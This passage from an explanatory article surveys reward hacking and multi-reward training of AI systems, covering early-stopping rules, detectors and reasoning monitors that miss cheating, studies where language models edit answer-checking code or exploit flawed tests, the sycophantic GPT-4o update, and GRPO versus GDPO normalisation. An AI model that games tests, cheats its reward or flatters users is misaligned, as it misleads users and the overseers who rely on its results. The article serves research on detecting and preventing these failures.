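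Karwowski and colleagues instead stop training early. Their rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of change in the policy drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's weight vector. In the example with x and y, the angle is 26.6 degrees and the threshold is 0.63. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit at first and by 0.45 once the agent has to trade y for x, so training stops where the true score peaks, at 16.

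In their experiments this prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to allow for the worst case. If the designer in the example valued x + 1.5y, the true score would have kept rising from 10 to 12, and stopping would have lost those two points.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the error in a measure, meaning the gap between the measure and the goal, as random. It proves that the effect of optimising the measure depends on how often extreme errors occur. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest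 scorers are increasingly the candidates with the largest errors. The car on the ramp fits this account well, since the gap between its contribution to average speed and its commute has no upper limit.

### Detecting a fall without seeing the true reward

In a real city, nobody may be able to measure the true reward often enough to notice a fall. Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect such a fall by comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one that people had checked. At regular points in a run, the detector calculates how differently the two policies would act in the same situation. It uses the mean or the range of these differences to score how suspicious the unknown policy is.

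The table shows the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Case | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
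| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong measure | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one case, and nobody could have known in advance which detector to use. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of problematic policies a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For the merge with a wrong weight, all three detectors scored at most 0.824, the same score they would have got by flagging all ten policies.

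The test was also easier than real monitoring, because one of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones. This kind of detector also has a built-in weakness, because any policy that improves on the trusted one must act differently from it.

Later detectors have done better but are still not reliable. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports a detector with 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall across 15 environments, so roughly one alarm in five was false and the detector missed nearly one case in five. For language models, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested monitors that read the model's written reasoning at fixed steps, and these failed to raise an alarm in three of six training runs.

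Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an early warning sign of cheating. They trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests that it could cheat. During training, they asked it whether given solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and how one might exploit the difference. The model got better at answering these questions before cheating became common, and this improvement predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did. The method is promising for models that can answer questions, but it would not help with a traffic controller, which cannot.

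### Whether more capable systems exploit more

Beigi and colleagues' model also repeated the Riverraid pattern. With more training, its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

The evidence on model size is more mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the code that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on the flawed reward, including one of the smaller ones, with 3 billion parameters. The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them on example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which happened to cheat. After further reinforcement learning, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, while two with 3 and 4 billion stayed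 below 20 per cent. But another 8-billion-parameter model hardly cheated at all, so size alone did not predict the result.

Comparisons of finished models often show the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, although every model had some gap. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also completed more than 86 per cent of the tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) contrasts DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

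These results don't contradict Pan and colleagues, who trained every agent on the flawed reward and changed one aspect of capability at a time. Finished models differ in training as well as ability. A stronger model can also solve more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. In the traffic simulator, however, no honest way of merging would have matched the average speed achieved by blocking the ramp.

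If that is right, stronger models should still cheat on tasks that are hard for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as the tasks got harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to problems harder than those it tested.

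## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Developers often train a language model on a weighted sum of scores. The model answers a prompt, and separate programs or models score the answer for qualities such as correctness, format, length, safety and user approval. The training software adds the weighted scores and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores come from exact checks, such as comparing a number with the known solution. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's judgements.

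*Magistral* (2025) gives all the weights for Mistral's first reasoning model. An answer to a mathematics problem earns 0.1 for following the required format, 0.9 for being correct and 0.1 for staying in the user's language. It loses up to 0.1 for running close to or over the length limit. An answer in the wrong format gets 0, and the software doesn't grade it any further. Among answers in the right format, language and length together can change the total by at most 0.2, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. This strict order of priority, like the one in Google Cloud's tournament example, is harder to arrange when the most important quality can't be checked exactly.

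### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI already combined several reward signals in training, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened "the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

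A new term can change which answer scores higher even if the weight on the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.3 on approval, the candid answer scores higher, 1.02 to 0.94. If the weight on approval is 0.6 instead, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.18 to 1.14.

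The flattering answer overtakes the candid one once the weight on signals favouring flattery passes 0.5, so two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. If two new signals favour flattery equally and each has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer stays ahead with either one but falls behind with both. OpenAI suspects something similar happened in its update, which also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account gives no weights and no experiment separating the changes, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs feedback contributed.

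The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is one of the metrics OpenAI uses in such trials, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by a measure it had trained the model to raise. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, winning was a separate check on the event points. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the trial users had liked it.

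OpenAI changed the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that a separate sycophancy score served as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, sycophancy scores fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

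### What a larger weight on approval does

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of approval better, because only its weight changed. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. (Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks instead of adding three scores for one answer.)

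In a test with real users, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a weight of 0.3 by 28 per cent. Users leave a heart on only about one message in 1,000, so the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights.

The heart predictor had seemed reliable because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier models, but Meta had not trained any of those models directly on the predictor's score. When Meta gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to raise the score.

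### When passing two tests counts as one

Even with good measures and weights, a later step in training can discard part of what the sum contains. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The software adds up the rewards for each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.
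4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages have more effect.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows what the third step loses. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each is scored on two tests worth 1 point apiece. The first answer fails both.

| Second answer | Totals | Average | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
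|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one test | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Passes both tests | 0, 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |

Under GRPO, an answer that passes both tests can get the same advantage as an answer that passes just one. Larger groups reduce the problem, because totals of 0, 1 and 2 in the same group get different advantages. But GRPO still assigns the same advantages to totals of 0, 0, 0, 1 as to totals of 0, 0, 0, 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

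GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. When the second answer passes both tests, each test contributes 0.71, for a total of 1.41. GDPO then rescales the totals across all the questions in the batch so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards.

GDPO doesn't restore every distinction between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers that score one point each, two by passing only the first test and the third by passing only the second. They write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights each answer's normalised scores for the two tests are exact opposites and sum to zero.

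Normalisation also can't recover information that the scores leave out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as compressing many criteria into one number, which gives very different behaviours the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument can earn equal rewards if the evaluator can't tell them apart.

### How much separate normalisation helps

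Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Correct: before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
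| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All six trained versions were less accurate than the original models, but training with GDPO reduced accuracy less than training with GRPO. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one.

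In a second task, models learned to call software tools in a required format. GDPO raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately gave format more effective weight, which may explain part of the gain.

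If GRPO subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it can assign different values to passing one test and passing two. That distinction alone was not enough for the model trained this way on tool calls, which never learned the format and scored 0 per cent on it.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison with a newer version of the benchmark in *SAW*. GDPO scored 33.8 per cent to GRPO's 32.6 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 35.6 per cent to GRPO's 36.3 with a 3-billion-parameter one. They argue that normalising each reward separately can amplify noise. Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, its answers' scores on that reward differ only by small, random amounts, which normalisation enlarges to the same scale as real differences.

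Suppose four answers score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a reward the model has nearly mastered, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 on one it is still learning. The first answer has the highest plain sum, at 1.30 against 1.00 for the second. If each reward is normalised separately before adding, the second answer leads by 0.72 to 0.28.

He and colleagues therefore give more weight to rewards that still vary widely relative to their average. The weighting raised the 3-billion-parameter model's GDPO result to 36.6 per cent, only slightly above plain GRPO. The results are averages over repeated evaluations, which don't show how much they would vary between training runs.

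### Models take the easy reward first

In the mathematics experiments, models trained with either method earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while their correctness fell. A model can shorten almost any answer, but it can't solve a hard problem just because the reward is large.

Liu and colleagues tried to restore the balance by lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the share of overlong answers. On AIME, that share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

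GRPO can cancel a weight. If every answer to a question is wrong, the answers differ only in their length reward. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 0.25, so the weight has no effect on that question, unless the training software skips such questions. This can't fully explain the insensitivity to the weights, because GDPO applies them after normalising and was also insensitive to them.

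Designers can't always predict which reward will be easy to learn. In a tool-calling run by He and colleagues, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the model learned most of the format later.

A different remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers:

| Answer | Plain sum, equal weights | Length counts only if correct |
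|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Any length weight below 1 would also rank a correct long answer above a wrong short one. But the model could still increase its reward by shortening answers to problems it can't solve. The condition prevents this by multiplying the length reward by correctness, much as the driving scores multiply progress by safety checks.

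With the condition, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO, compared with 55.4 per cent for the original model. But overlong answers also became more common, rising from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent under GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent under GDPO. Changing the weight on length now had a steadier effect, though Liu and colleagues tested this on only one model.

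Magistral's format rule is also a condition, but there the easy requirement comes first. The software has to find the final answer before checking it, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns no reward for correctness.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer who wants answers of a certain length may find it easier to name the length than to choose a weight. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the task reward while keeping the average length within a budget of B tokens. During training, an answer of length L scores

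r − λ(L − B)/B

where r is the task reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average answer is over budget and falls, to no lower than zero, when it is under. With a budget of 4,000 tokens and λ at 0.2, an answer of 6,000 tokens loses 0.1 points. The score is still a weighted sum at any given moment, but the software looks for the exchange rate that meets the limit. Because the budget applies to the average, the model can use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones.

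OpenAI describes its safety training for GPT-5 in similar terms, as maximising helpfulness within the constraints of its safety policy. It reports that this made answers safer and more helpful than training the model to refuse forbidden requests did. That comparison doesn't show whether a constraint works better than a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety.

### Giving the model the weights as input

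A single set of weights also has to suit every user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that one default personality can't capture every preference. Designers could instead train a model that takes the weights as input, like the game agents whose style a user can change during play.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) introduced D3PO, which, like GDPO, keeps the rewards separate until late in the calculation. If an action has an advantage of 10 for speed and −9 for energy use, adding them with weights of 0.5 each leaves 0.5. D3PO instead calculates an update for each objective, limits its size, and only then applies the weights. Without the limits, applying the weights last would make no difference, because the opposing updates would still cancel.

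D3PO also penalises the policy if its behaviour doesn't change enough when the weights change. This addresses a common failure in which the policy acts the same way whatever the weights are. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, D3PO reached a hypervolume of 403,000, compared with 208,000 for the best of five other methods. Removing either feature left it with a single compromise between the objectives.

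Ambadkar and colleagues tested D3PO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. They acknowledge that its weighted sum can't find solutions on the concave parts of a Pareto front. In a chatbot, adjustable weights would let users choose how much approval counts, but a high weight on approval would still reward flattery if the approval measure did.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues on economic grounds for applying preferences after training. A system trained for one fixed trade-off may never learn distinctions that matter under another, and later adjustments can't recover them. Gans assumes that building the preferences into training makes extra information less valuable to the learner, and that people can make good use of the more detailed output. If people find that output too difficult to use, building the preferences in can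 be better.

### Whether better weights would be enough

Many of these comparisons use equal weights, so a plain sum with well-chosen weights might have done as well. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine existing ways of combining rewards, including a weighted sum, Chebyshev scoring and a method based on constraints. They rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness on mathematics problems.

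The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. More elaborate methods did not reliably prevent this loss of accuracy. In a separate comparison on that model, Chebyshev scoring and the constraint method had the highest final accuracy, 0.44, but every existing method that learned the task fell at least 0.10 from its peak. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, seven of the nine methods improved all three rewards together, and the plain sum was the only one that lost substantial accuracy after its peak.

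Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a rule about small training steps. A step tends to raise a reward if that reward has a positive covariance with the total score across the model's current answers. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of −0.1 with conciseness. If both weights are 1, accuracy's covariance with the total is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so accuracy should rise. Raising the weight on conciseness to 3 changes that covariance to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so accuracy should fall. But the rule did not predict the main failure, in which accuracy fell from its peak although its covariance with the total was negative on fewer than 1 per cent of the training prompts.

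Their own method, COVER, raises a reward's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, accuracy ended with 74 per cent of the total weight. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. This result partly supports the reply, because COVER still uses a weighted sum and only changes the weights. On an easier set of mathematics problems, where the rewards rose together, the equally weighted sum was slightly more accurate than COVER (0.848 against 0.830).

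*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also found that changing the weights during training worked better than keeping them fixed. The gains were limited for two models with 8 billion parameters, for which shorter answers were consistently less accurate and changing the weights could not remove that conflict.

The reply is weakest where a model can score well on one reward by doing badly on another. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news articles, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness improved, since such a short summary has little room for false statements, but the score for covering the article's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. COVER did not prevent or reverse this collapse.
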